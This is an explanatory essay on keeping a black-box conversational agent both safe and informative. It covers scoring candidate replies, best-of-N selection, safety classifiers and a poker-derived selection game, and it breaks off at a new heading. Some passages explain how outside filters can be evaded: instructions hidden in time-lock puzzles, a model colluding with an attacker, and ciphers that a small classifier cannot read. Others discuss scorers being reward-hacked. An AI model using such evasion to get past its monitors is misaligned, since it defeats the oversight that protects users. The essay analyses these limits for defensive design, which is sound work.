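# Keeping a Black-Box Conversational Agent Both Safe and Informative

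## The problem: a model that can be questioned but not changed

A conversational agent is a program that answers people in ordinary language, such as the assistant on a bank's website or the tutor in a homework app. Many such agents run on a large language model, a system that a laboratory like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has trained on enormous amounts of text. The company offering the agent usually did not train the model and does not own a copy. It pays to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive text back.

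That company is the deployer. It builds the service and is responsible for the replies, but it cannot see or change the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model responds. This makes the model a black-box model. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a small or medium-sized firm that wants a language model at the core of its product but lacks the capacity to build or retrain one. The firm still needs replies that help its customers and stay within safety limits. It can build software around the model that controls the input and chooses which of several possible replies to send.

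### Three levels of access

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. An outsider may get only the finished text, some of the probabilities too, or access to the whole model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, terms borrowed from software testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to outside evaluators who test models before release. Evaluators want to find out what a model can do, while a deployer wants to control what reaches a customer, but the same levels work well enough for deployers.

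A deployer with only text access can still write standing instructions for the model, collect several replies to the same message, ask the model to judge one of its own replies, pass a reply to a second model for checking, or withhold a reply. It is harder to measure precisely how unsure the model is that a reply is harmful. One way is to ask many times and count the answers. If the model would answer "yes" 30% of the time, twenty independent queries give an estimate with a standard error of about ten percentage points. Reducing that error to one point takes about 2,100 queries for each reply.

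Token probabilities remove the need for repeated queries, since a single query returns the probability the model assigns to "yes" and to "no". Charnock and colleagues list lower variance among the benefits of this kind of access. They also point out that outsiders can use the same probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which gives a laboratory a reason to withhold them.

A deployer with access to the weights can also read the model's internal state as it writes, steer that state, or train the model further. But the network is very complicated and hard to make sense of, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives as a reason for concentrating on black-box methods.

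The difference between the lower two levels of access matters for the safety game, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's method of choosing among answers by solving a small optimisation problem. They call it a black-box method, but its built-in scoring uses the model's probabilities for YES and NO, which is grey-box access by the definitions above. A deployer who can see only the model's text can still use the method, but must get the scores from another source.

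Deployers increasingly have access only to a model's text. According to *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024), in early 2024 OpenAI's interface to GPT-4 returned the five most likely tokens with their probabilities, while Anthropic's interface to Claude returned no probabilities. Google added token probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why the probabilities had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and the reply was that this was intended behaviour for the 3.x models.

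OpenAI's current interface allows requests for token probabilities only when the model does not reason before it answers, according to the company's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so a deployer that wants probabilities from this family has to use one of the smaller GPT-6 models that can run without reasoning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface through which software written for OpenAI's models can call Claude. The interface ignores requests for probabilities and returns exactly one reply per request. On recent models, it also does not let the deployer adjust the temperature, which controls how varied the replies are.

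Changing the model has become harder too. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retirements. Newcomers lost access on May 7, 2026, and the last active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model. Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere. The software vendor Tessl, writing about OpenAI's decision, noted that large customers could still fine-tune Gemini and Claude through cloud services, and anyone with the hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public. But a deployer that wants the strongest model on the market will generally get it as a black box.

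### Two aims, two ways to fail

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh illustrate the deployer's choice with three answers to a user who asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. The risky answer names two common household products that produce a toxic gas when combined. The empty one only tells the user not to create chemical reactions at home because it can be dangerous. The balanced one suggests mixing baking soda with vinegar to watch an acid react with a base, and recommends a supervised laboratory for anything more advanced.

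Informativeness is how well a reply gives the user what they asked for. The papers mostly call it helpfulness. Safety is how well replies avoid harm, as the deployer's rules define it. In the safety game, each possible reply gets a helpfulness score and a risk score representing how likely the reply is to break the safety policy.

The empty answer is an example of a fallback, a default reply that the system sends when nothing better is acceptable. It is usually a refusal or general advice. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh stipulate that the fallback contains no useful information and carries no risk, which gives them a zero point for measuring other replies. This works as a baseline, but real refusals can carry risk. If a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed something, for example, a refusal could put the child at risk.

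An agent can make two kinds of error: over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, and unsafe compliance, which is giving real help with a request it should have declined. It can avoid all unsafe compliance by sending the fallback every time, or all over-refusal by answering everything. So a low rate of unsafe compliance is not evidence of a good agent until the same system has also been tested for over-refusal.

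### Why the aims conflict, and where they only seem to

The system receives a user's message but not the purpose behind it. The question about a strong chemical reaction could come, in identical words, from a parent planning a rainy-day activity or from someone who wants to hurt a housemate. Any rule the deployer adopts for that message applies to both people. The safety game starts from this problem, because the system has to commit to a way of replying before anyone knows whether the user's intent is innocent.

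A little arithmetic shows what hangs on this. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a certain message mean harm. A full answer brings a benefit *b* to each harmless sender and does damage *c* when it goes to a harmful one. Compared with refusing, answering pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*.

If one sender in a hundred means harm, a full answer is worth giving as long as the damage is less than 99 times the benefit. Most questions about cleaning products pass this test easily. A request for a working nerve agent recipe fails it even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, because *c* is so large. For requests in between, the deployer has to guess both *p* and *c*, so two careful deployers can reach different decisions without either making a mistake.

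The same fact can also be used to cause harm or prevent it. The risky answer in the chemistry example uses the same information as the bottle's warning label, which tells people not to mix the two products. Someone cleaning a bathroom needs that information, so removing it from every reply would make the agent less informative and, for that person, less safe.

Still, part of the conflict is only apparent, because the inequality above compares only a full answer with a refusal. The balanced answer gives the parent most of what they wanted and gives the would-be poisoner almost nothing. A system that had been sending the empty answer could switch to the balanced one and become more informative with hardly any loss of safety. The researchers use "frontier" for the settings at which such gains run out, where raising either safety or informativeness lowers the other.

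Some requests lie at the frontier, where an answer can be made safer only by making it less informative. A nurse who asks for the lethal dose of a common painkiller needs the number, but so does a person planning an overdose. General advice about painkillers without the number is a poor answer for the nurse, however well it is phrased.

### Where the two aims came from

The current vocabulary comes from Anthropic, where Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory replies, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice. They expected the criteria to clash and the best behaviour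 to be a compromise. They also wrote that what counts as harm depends on the user, the time and the place, and that those who deploy an AI will have to take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

Four months later, in April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues published measurements of the clash in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid workers to compare pairs of replies and used the comparisons to train preference models, which predict the reply a person would favour. They then trained the assistant to score well with those models. For helpfulness, the workers picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

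Some of the early assistants from this work were nearly useless on delicate subjects, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their own data. Workers had marked only the worst replies, so the data taught the assistant what to avoid but contained no examples of good answers to harmful requests. Simply saying that it could not answer was easy to learn and probably enough to score very well. Bai and colleagues wanted a model they nicknamed the "hostage negotiator", which would give an early version of the third answer by explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it.

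Their results also suggest that the tension can be reduced. Preference models trained on a mixture of both kinds of comparison learned from both, and larger models did better on both at once. Assistants trained for both aims were very helpful, and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone.

### Why the laboratory's training does not settle the matter

If training can reconcile the two aims this well, a recipe site may need only a well-trained model. But *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) points out that training of this kind yields one fixed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The laboratory chooses that balance for all its customers, and a customer who reaches the model only through an API often cannot apply the training methods that would change it. A children's tutoring service and a poison-control line have different users, and so a different *p*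 and *c* for the same message. They also answer to different regulators, and a court may hold them liable for different things. Rules also change, and the deployer cannot have the model retrained each time.

The model behind the service may also change. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, for example, shuts down on December 11, 2026. A deployer that has adjusted its safety settings to one model has to check them again on the next.

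Standing instructions are a partial solution. Askell and colleagues gave their models a prompt of 14 invented conversations, none of which showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, and found that the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. But an instruction does not measure how much risk remains, and it cannot keep that risk below a chosen limit.

Making an agent more cautious from outside is also much easier than making it more forthcoming. The surrounding software can replace any reply with the fallback. But if the model refuses the nurse's question every time, under every instruction the deployer can think of, no rule for choosing among its replies will produce the answer.

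### The working parts

The layer around the model starts with candidates, which are possible replies to one message. The deployer can get them by querying the same model repeatedly, varying the instructions, or querying several models. For the chemistry question, the candidates might be the three answers above, with the empty one as the fallback.

A scorer then rates each candidate's helpfulness and risk. The scorer may be the model itself, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or another language model. A rule called the selector uses these scores to choose the reply. The simplest selector discards every candidate above some risk threshold and sends the most helpful of the rest. The safety game instead limits the average extra risk over a set of weighted candidates.

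Some messages are too uncertain for the selector to handle alone. Overman and Bayati's system passes these to a more conservative model or a human expert, and it works with text-only access. Handing over a message takes time and money, so the deployer needs a principled rule for when to do it.

So far, each message is handled separately, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh list among the limits of their method. But a real user can ask for a dangerous procedure in ten innocent-looking pieces, or explain in the fourth message that they are a nurse, so the layer needs some way to keep track of what the user has said earlier in the conversation.

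Measurement comes last, but a sensible deployer starts on it early. The deployer runs the whole system on both harmless and harmful requests and counts the errors on each, before launch and again whenever the model, the rules or the users change.

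## Producing candidate answers and scoring them

A selector can only send an answer that the system has already produced, so the deployer first has to get at least one good answer into the pool of candidates, then score the pool well enough for the selector to find it.

### Getting several answers to one message

The simplest method is to send the same message several times. The replies differ because the software picks tokens at random, and they differ more at a higher temperature. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh did this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common falsehoods, and drew ten short answers to each question from the model under test.

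The number of samples needed depends on how often the model produces a good one. Suppose 15% of its replies to a certain message are both safe and useful. The chance that at least one of *N* independent replies is both safe and useful is then 1 − 0.85^*N*, which is 48% for four replies, 80% for ten, and 95% for nineteen.

That calculation applies to a single message. A deployer can't apply it directly to a 15% rate measured over a whole day's traffic, because the rate differs between messages. Suppose the model gives a good reply 30% of the time to half the messages and never to the other half. The average is still 15%, but four samples produce at least one good reply for only 38% of messages, ten do so for 49%, and no number of samples gets past 50%. If the model always refuses the nurse's question about a lethal dose, the deployer has to change the request, because asking it again is a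 waste of money.

Usually that means changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer sends along with the user's message. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh did this in a test on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests such as writing and coding tasks. They generated four candidates per message, each under a different instruction:

- answer helpfully, with caveats where appropriate;
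- be as complete and specific as possible;
- put avoiding harm first, and keep specifics to a minimum where there could be a safety concern;
- answer briefly and directly, without hedging.

The four candidates were meant to range from cautious to forthcoming, because if all carried the same risk, the selector could not trade safety against informativeness.

Varying the instructions also helps when the deployer doesn't know which style will suit a message. If one of the four styles gives a good reply 60% of the time and the other three never do, the average rate is again 15%. But taking one sample from each style gives a good reply 60% of the time, compared with 48% for four samples whose styles are picked at random. On recent Claude models, where the deployer cannot adjust the temperature, varying the instructions is the main remaining way to get varied replies.

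Another option is to send a draft back to the model and ask for a revision. This suits a draft that is mostly good, such as one that describes the baking-soda experiment and then suggests trying something stronger with bleach. A revision can remove the bad part and keep the good part, which sampling again might lose. But the user waits longer for a second pass, and the model may cut a useful warning or leave the dangerous line in, so the revision needs to be scored like any other candidate.

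### How laboratories have changed what the model offers

The candidate answers in the pool depend mostly on how the laboratory trained the model. OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a message was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this was with two messages about igniting a firework compound from a distance, both asking for the same technical figures. OpenAI's o3 model gave the figures in full when the message read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording was blunter.

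Their replacement, safe-completion training, grades the reply instead of the message. While the model is learning, two scoring models rate each of its replies between 0 and 1, one for keeping to the safety policy (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

If a request touches on something dangerous, a full answer might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1.0, and its reward of 0.6 makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a pointer to a lawful way of doing the same thing.

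OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Previously, the model had to refuse any request for advice that could assist a crime. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the reply would make it materially easier to cause harm, so the model may outline car thieves' well-known methods but may not give a working procedure. If the user says they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

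To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 real ChatGPT messages on safety-related topics. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use messages, which could serve an innocent or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the other version on the rest. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 messages. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% for the other version, and found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

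The failures became milder too. Among the unsafe replies to a set of 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5, the first model OpenAI released with the new training. (Those two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.)

Some of the measured gain in helpfulness comes from the grading scale. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal 1 point out of 4 and a reply with general safety advice 2, so a model could gain a point by adding advice the user may not have wanted. The human comparisons are better evidence of helpfulness. In the controlled test, results were slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably low in severity.

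This training gives a deployer a larger share of replies like the baking-soda answer, which raises the 15% in the coverage calculation. It may also make the candidates more alike, and ten samples of the same careful overview are hardly better than one. The laboratory still decides how much detail the overview gives, so a service for licensed fireworks technicians can't get the ignition figures by drawing more samples.

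OpenAI still organises its safety tests around safe completions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on them, with separate tests for users under 18 and for models acting as agents, and the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps the heading. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work by other researchers that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives.

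But the balance changes from one version to the next. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the model had become easier to trick (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Behind the interface, OpenAI says it combines the model's trained refusals with separate safety classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's test set to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A security firm that built its service on the earlier model could get far fewer candidate answers from the later one, even if its own code stayed the same.

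### Best-of-N

In best-of-*N* sampling, the system draws replies *y*₁ to *y*_*N* to a message *x*, computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) for each, and returns the reply with the highest score. The method needs access only to the model's text output.

Producing several candidates costs more than producing one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. At those prices, a 400-token reply to a 2,000-token input, including instructions, costs 3.2 cents. Ten candidates cost 32 cents at full price, or about 18 cents if the repeated input is billed at the cached price. These figures leave out scoring and any tokens the model uses for reasoning. The user also has to wait for the slowest candidate and then for the scores, so the service can't show the reply word by word as the model writes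 it.

A larger *N* can also make the answers worse. If the scorer sometimes gives a bad reply a very high score, drawing more replies makes such a mistake more likely, and best-of-*N* will then pick that reply. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that choosing the top-scoring reply can worsen reward hacking when the scorer is flawed. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance in earlier experiments commonly rose with *N* at first and then fell. Combining several scorers reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

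Suppose, as in the coverage calculation, that 15% of replies are safe and useful, and that another 2% are harmful but the scorer wrongly ranks them above all the others. Best-of-*N* then returns a good answer only if the pool contains at least one good reply and none of these harmful ones, which has probability 0.98^*N* − 0.83^*N*.

| Candidates (*N*) | Chance of sending a good answer |
|---|---|
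| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 13 | 68% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

With these numbers, generating thirteen candidates works best, and generating a hundred works worse than sending the first reply.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-*N* with a well-tuned *N* is optimal, both in the quality it reaches and in the number of samples it needs, when quality and scorer error are measured by comparing replies. They measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the chosen reply to a reference reply (ties count half), and scorer error by how often the scorer disagrees with the true preference between two typical replies. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-*N* suboptimal, but they assumed that every reply has a true quality in points and measured the scorer by its squared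 error in those points. Sriraman and Block object that nobody observes such points in open-ended conversation, where people compare pairs of replies instead.

*N* still has to be tuned, because too many candidates lead to reward hacking here too. Sriraman and Block therefore add a variant that penalises replies the model would rarely produce, and prove that its performance does not degrade as *N* grows.

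A deployer might reasonably hesitate to rely on this result for safety, though, because the win rate counts a reply that is slightly duller than the reference as the same loss as a reply that explains how to make poison gas. A system could have an excellent win rate and still be unfit to release. This is why the safety game scores helpfulness and risk separately.

### Self-probing: asking the model about its own answers

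In the safety game's built-in method, called self-probing, the model that wrote the candidates also scores them. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh ask it whether each candidate answers the message well and, separately, whether it is potentially harmful or against policy. For each question, the software then reads the probability that the model's next token is YES and the probability that it is NO.

These two probabilities rarely add up to one, because the model also gives some weight to other openings, such as "It depends". To remove that leftover, let *y* be the logarithm of the probability of YES and *n* the logarithm of the probability of NO, and compute

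log *P* = *y* − log(*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*).

This score is the logarithm of YES's share of the combined probability of the two answers. It is zero or less, and the closer it is to zero, the stronger the YES. Finally, the software scores the fallback the same way and subtracts that score from the candidate's.

Here is how it might go for the baking-soda answer, with invented probabilities:

| Question | Reply | YES | NO | Share of YES | log *P* |
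|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | Baking soda | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Harmful? | Fallback | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Helpful? | Baking soda | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Helpful? | Fallback | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The extra risk of the baking-soda answer is −2.30 − (−3.91) = 1.61, and its gain in helpfulness is −0.22 − (−3.00), or about 2.77. The selector's only inputs are these two differences.

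Because the scores are logarithms, the difference between two scores reflects the ratio of their shares of YES. An extra risk of 1.61 means that the reply's share is five times the fallback's, whether it rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. Most people would find the second reply far more worrying, but a single risk budget treats the two as equal. A deployer who wants to limit the actual probability of harm would need to use the shares themselves rather than their logarithms. The subtraction also makes the fallback's score unusually important, since an error in it shifts the extra risk of every candidate for that message by the same amount.

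Nguyen and Tran-Thanh have the model score its own answers on the grounds that many models are better at spotting flaws in a finished answer than at writing the best safe answer from scratch. They also cite evidence that self-evaluation is noisy and can break down when someone is trying to manipulate the model, so they treat the scores as readings from an imperfect sensor. Manipulation is a particular worry because the scoring question includes the user's message, so a trick that got the model to write a harmful reply may still work when the model judges that reply.

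### Scoring without token probabilities

Self-probing needs token probabilities, which most of the strongest models don't provide. A deployer can score those models' candidate answers with a smaller GPT-6 model running without reasoning, or with a model with public weights. But the scorer is then different from the model that wrote the answers, so results for self-probing may not apply.

When only text is available, the closest substitute is to ask the same yes/no question repeatedly and count the answers. This works reasonably well for middling probabilities but poorly for small ones, which are mostly what a safety check has to measure. If the true share of YES is 2%, asking twenty times will produce no YES 67% of the time. The estimate is then zero, and the formula breaks down because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

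A standard repair is to add half a count to both the YES and the NO totals. Zero YES answers out of twenty then becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and one YES becomes 1.5/21, or 7.1%. The arithmetic works again, but one stray YES moves the risk score by 1.10, about two thirds of the extra risk in the baking-soda example. Measuring a 2% share with a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale takes about 4,900 questions per candidate. A deployer who has to count should use a coarser rule, such as rejecting any candidate that gets two or more YES answers out of twenty, and should work out beforehand how often that rule will be wrong.

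The model can also output a score, such as a risk from 0 to 100, in a single query. Averaging the scores from several queries reduces random error. If scores for the same reply have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of nine has a standard error of 5. Averaging doesn't reduce consistent bias, so if the model always rates medical answers too high, the average will also be too high, regardless of the number of queries.

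Written scores are often coarse as well. In the AlpacaEval study, another model rated the helpfulness of each candidate as 1, 2 or 3. With four candidates and three possible scores, at least two candidates must tie on every message.

The deployer has to check written scores against human judgement to learn what they mean. If people examine 200 replies that the model gave a risk score of 30 and find 8 of them unsafe, then a score of 30 means a risk of about 4%, give or take 1.4 points. The check takes work, but it puts the scores on a scale that people can reason about. Raw token probabilities need the same check, since a 10% share of YES may not correspond to a 10% chance of harm.

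### Using a separate classifier

A deployer can avoid the whole problem of access by running its own scorer. Llama-Guard-3-8B is a safety classifier from Meta with public weights, so anyone who hosts it can read its probabilities. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested it on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Each request comes with 16 ready-made replies from various language models, and human annotators have marked whether each reply gives real help. That makes 7,040 judgements:

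| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard: unsafe | 1,236 | 852 |
| Llama-Guard: safe | 903 | 4,049 |

The classifier agreed with the humans on 75.1% of replies, and self-probes agreed on 70.5%. The classifier missed 42% of the unsafe replies and flagged 17% of the safe ones.

Both figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Because 4,901 of the replies were safe, a program that called every reply safe would have agreed with the humans 69.6% of the time. Self-probing beat that baseline by less than one percentage point.

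That comparison slightly understates how useful the scorers are for selecting replies. Agreement depends on where the line between YES and NO is drawn, but a selector mostly needs scores that rank the replies to one message roughly correctly, and a scorer can do that even with the line in the wrong place. Still, the 70.5% figure does not show that a model can tell when its own replies are dangerous.

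Llama-Guard's error rates are also specific to this set of replies. All the requests in SORRY-Bench are unsafe, so even the safe replies tend to discuss topics such as weapons and fraud, which makes them easy to flag by mistake. On the everyday AlpacaEval requests, Llama-Guard's probabilities of "unsafe" clustered between 0.001 and 0.04, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have flagged almost nothing. Some of the disagreement may also come from different criteria, because the humans judged whether a reply fulfilled the request, while the classifier applies its own list of harms.

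Classifiers can be improved without making them bigger. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier against a text generator built on a model without safety training. They start with texts labelled safe or unsafe. The generator writes eight new versions of each text, aiming to preserve its label, and the classifier labels them. The researchers add the versions it gets wrong to its training data and train the generator to write more like them. They then retrain the classifier from scratch on the larger collection and repeat the cycle.

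In symbols, the two models play the game

min_θ max_φ E[−log *p*_θ(label | text)] − β·*D*(*p*_φ, *p*_ref).

The expectation is the classifier's average error on the generator's texts. Training adjusts the classifier, θ, to reduce this error and the generator, φ, to increase it. The last term measures how far the generator has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting, which keeps the generator from raising the error by writing gibberish. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that training converges to it with a suitable β. The proof assumes that each side can choose any probability distribution, which real networks can only approximate. The equilibrium also concerns only texts that the generator writes, and users may write different ones.

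Deng and colleagues report an average F1 score of 74.9 across six English benchmarks for their classifier, against 63.4 for Llama-Guard-3-8B. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Their classifier has half a billion weights, a sixteenth as many as Llama-Guard, and takes 16 milliseconds per text instead of 59. The speed matters because the classifier has to score ten candidates for every message.

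However, much of the new classifier's average lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where it scored 91.7 and Llama-Guard scored 48.5. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 11.5 points to about 5. Llama-Guard scored higher on two of the six benchmarks, including XSTest (88.4 to 82.3), which tests whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless questions that sound dangerous. A deployer worried about over-refusal might prefer Llama-Guard, even though it is older and slower. The sensible course is to label a few hundred replies from the service's own traffic and see which classifier does better on them.

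### A limit on every outside filter

Better training will improve these scorers, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient scorer can work for every model. They consider a filter that reads the user's message and decides whether to pass it on. They require the filter to let through nearly all innocent messages, since otherwise it could block everything, and assume that it runs significantly faster than the model it protects.

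The argument rests on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. An attacker puts a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. A model built to look for the puzzle has enough time to solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter does not. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter cannot tell the message from an innocent one.

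Two further theorems drop the assumption that the filter is faster. They assume instead that the model cooperates with the attacker, using either a secret key they share or the model's public key. In that case, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the message.

Checking the replies has the same problem. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is a second model, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's replies are harmful by that standard but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. They also extend the argument to filters that rewrite a message instead of blocking it, and conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model and that black-box access "will not suffice".

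For a deployer, that conclusion is too strong. The theorems show that bad models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They respond that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program running on Ethereum. That is a fair reason to distrust anyone who promises a filter that works for every model against every attacker, but not a reason to expect a particular filter to fail on a particular day. Parents asking about chemistry experiments do not encode time-lock puzzles in their wording, and the theorems give no estimate of how often anyone will. Finding out what a filter misses in ordinary traffic takes measurement, as with the 42% above.

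The time-lock argument applies only when the filter is faster than the model. It does not cover self-probing, because a model that scores its own replies is as powerful as the model it filters. But if the model is secretly working for the attacker, its scores are worthless. Self-probing makes sense for a deployer who thinks the model is well-intentioned but fallible.

A weaker form of the same gap does occur in practice when a user asks for the reply in a cipher or a rare language that the main model handles easily but a small classifier cannot read. Developers can either block text that the scorer can't read or pay for a stronger scorer.

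Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay looked for the limit experimentally in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (July 2026). They applied several kinds of filter to a range of current models, sent the models messages designed to draw out harmful replies, and increased the number of queries the filters could use. As this number grew, the rate of harmful replies fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every filter.

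The exact height of that floor means little, because they identified harm by looking for keywords. This method can count a refusal as harmful if it repeats a dangerous word, and can miss a harmful reply that uses none of the keywords. A floor can also arise without any cryptography. A filter that only picks among samples will level off, as the coverage sum did, because for some messages every sample is bad, however many are drawn. Sending the fallback whenever all the candidates score badly removes the part of the floor that the scorer can detect, but it also causes an unnecessary refusal whenever the scorer wrongly rejects every candidate.

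## The safety game: choosing an answer by linear programming

Once the candidates are scored, the selector in Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's safety game assigns each one a probability. The system then draws the reply at random from this mixture, and the limit on risk applies to the mixture's average risk. The idea comes from programs that play poker.

### How poker programs adapt safely

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a program to solve in full. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the standard workaround. Before play, the program solves a simplified version of the game to get a rough strategy for every situation, called the blueprint. During play, it computes a finer strategy for the situation it has reached. Brown and Sandholm's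 methods for computing this finer strategy were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at this form of poker.

The finer strategy can be worse than the blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's example, Ann sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, but Bob does not. Ann can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can play, and Bob then either guesses how it landed or gives up. He wins a dollar from her if he guesses right and pays her a dollar otherwise.

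Bob's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and give up otherwise. Ann's best response earns her 50 cents a round. The blueprint also predicts that 60% of the coins Ann plays will be heads. If Bob trusts this prediction, his best move is to guess heads every time. But then Ann can sell every coin that lands heads and play every coin that lands tails, which earns her 75 cents a round, 25 cents more than she could make against the blueprint.

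The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse it does against the best possible opponent than a perfect strategy would. A perfect strategy would hold Ann to zero in this game, so Bob's exploitability rose from 50 to 75 cents. Brown and Sandholm call a method safe if the new strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. One way to ensure this is to change the game that the program solves during play so that Ann may opt out and collect whatever she could have made against the blueprint. Bob's new strategy then has to be good enough that she gains nothing by playing on. *Safe Test-Time Reinforcement learning for Imperfect Information Games* (2026) shows that programs that keep training during play can become highly exploitable without such a safeguard.

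Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, applied the same standard to programs that try to profit from an opponent's weaknesses. They call it adaptation safety. If σ is the blueprint, σ′ the adapted strategy and exp the exploitability, a method has adaptation safety when, for every blueprint,

exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ).

Their example is rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake. The blueprint plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to someone who always plays scissors. Switching to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 turns that loss into an equal gain. An opponent who notices the switch can respond by always playing paper, but wins only a quarter of a point per round, no more than the best opponent could already win against the blueprint. Always playing rock would earn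 a full point per round from the scissors player, but could lose a full point per round if that player switched to paper.

In tests on two simplified forms of poker, Ge and colleagues' program stayed less exploitable than its blueprint even when its model of the opponent was badly wrong. Conversational agents need similar protection when they misjudge a user, because someone with a dangerous request can word it the way a curious parent would.

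### From poker to a linear program

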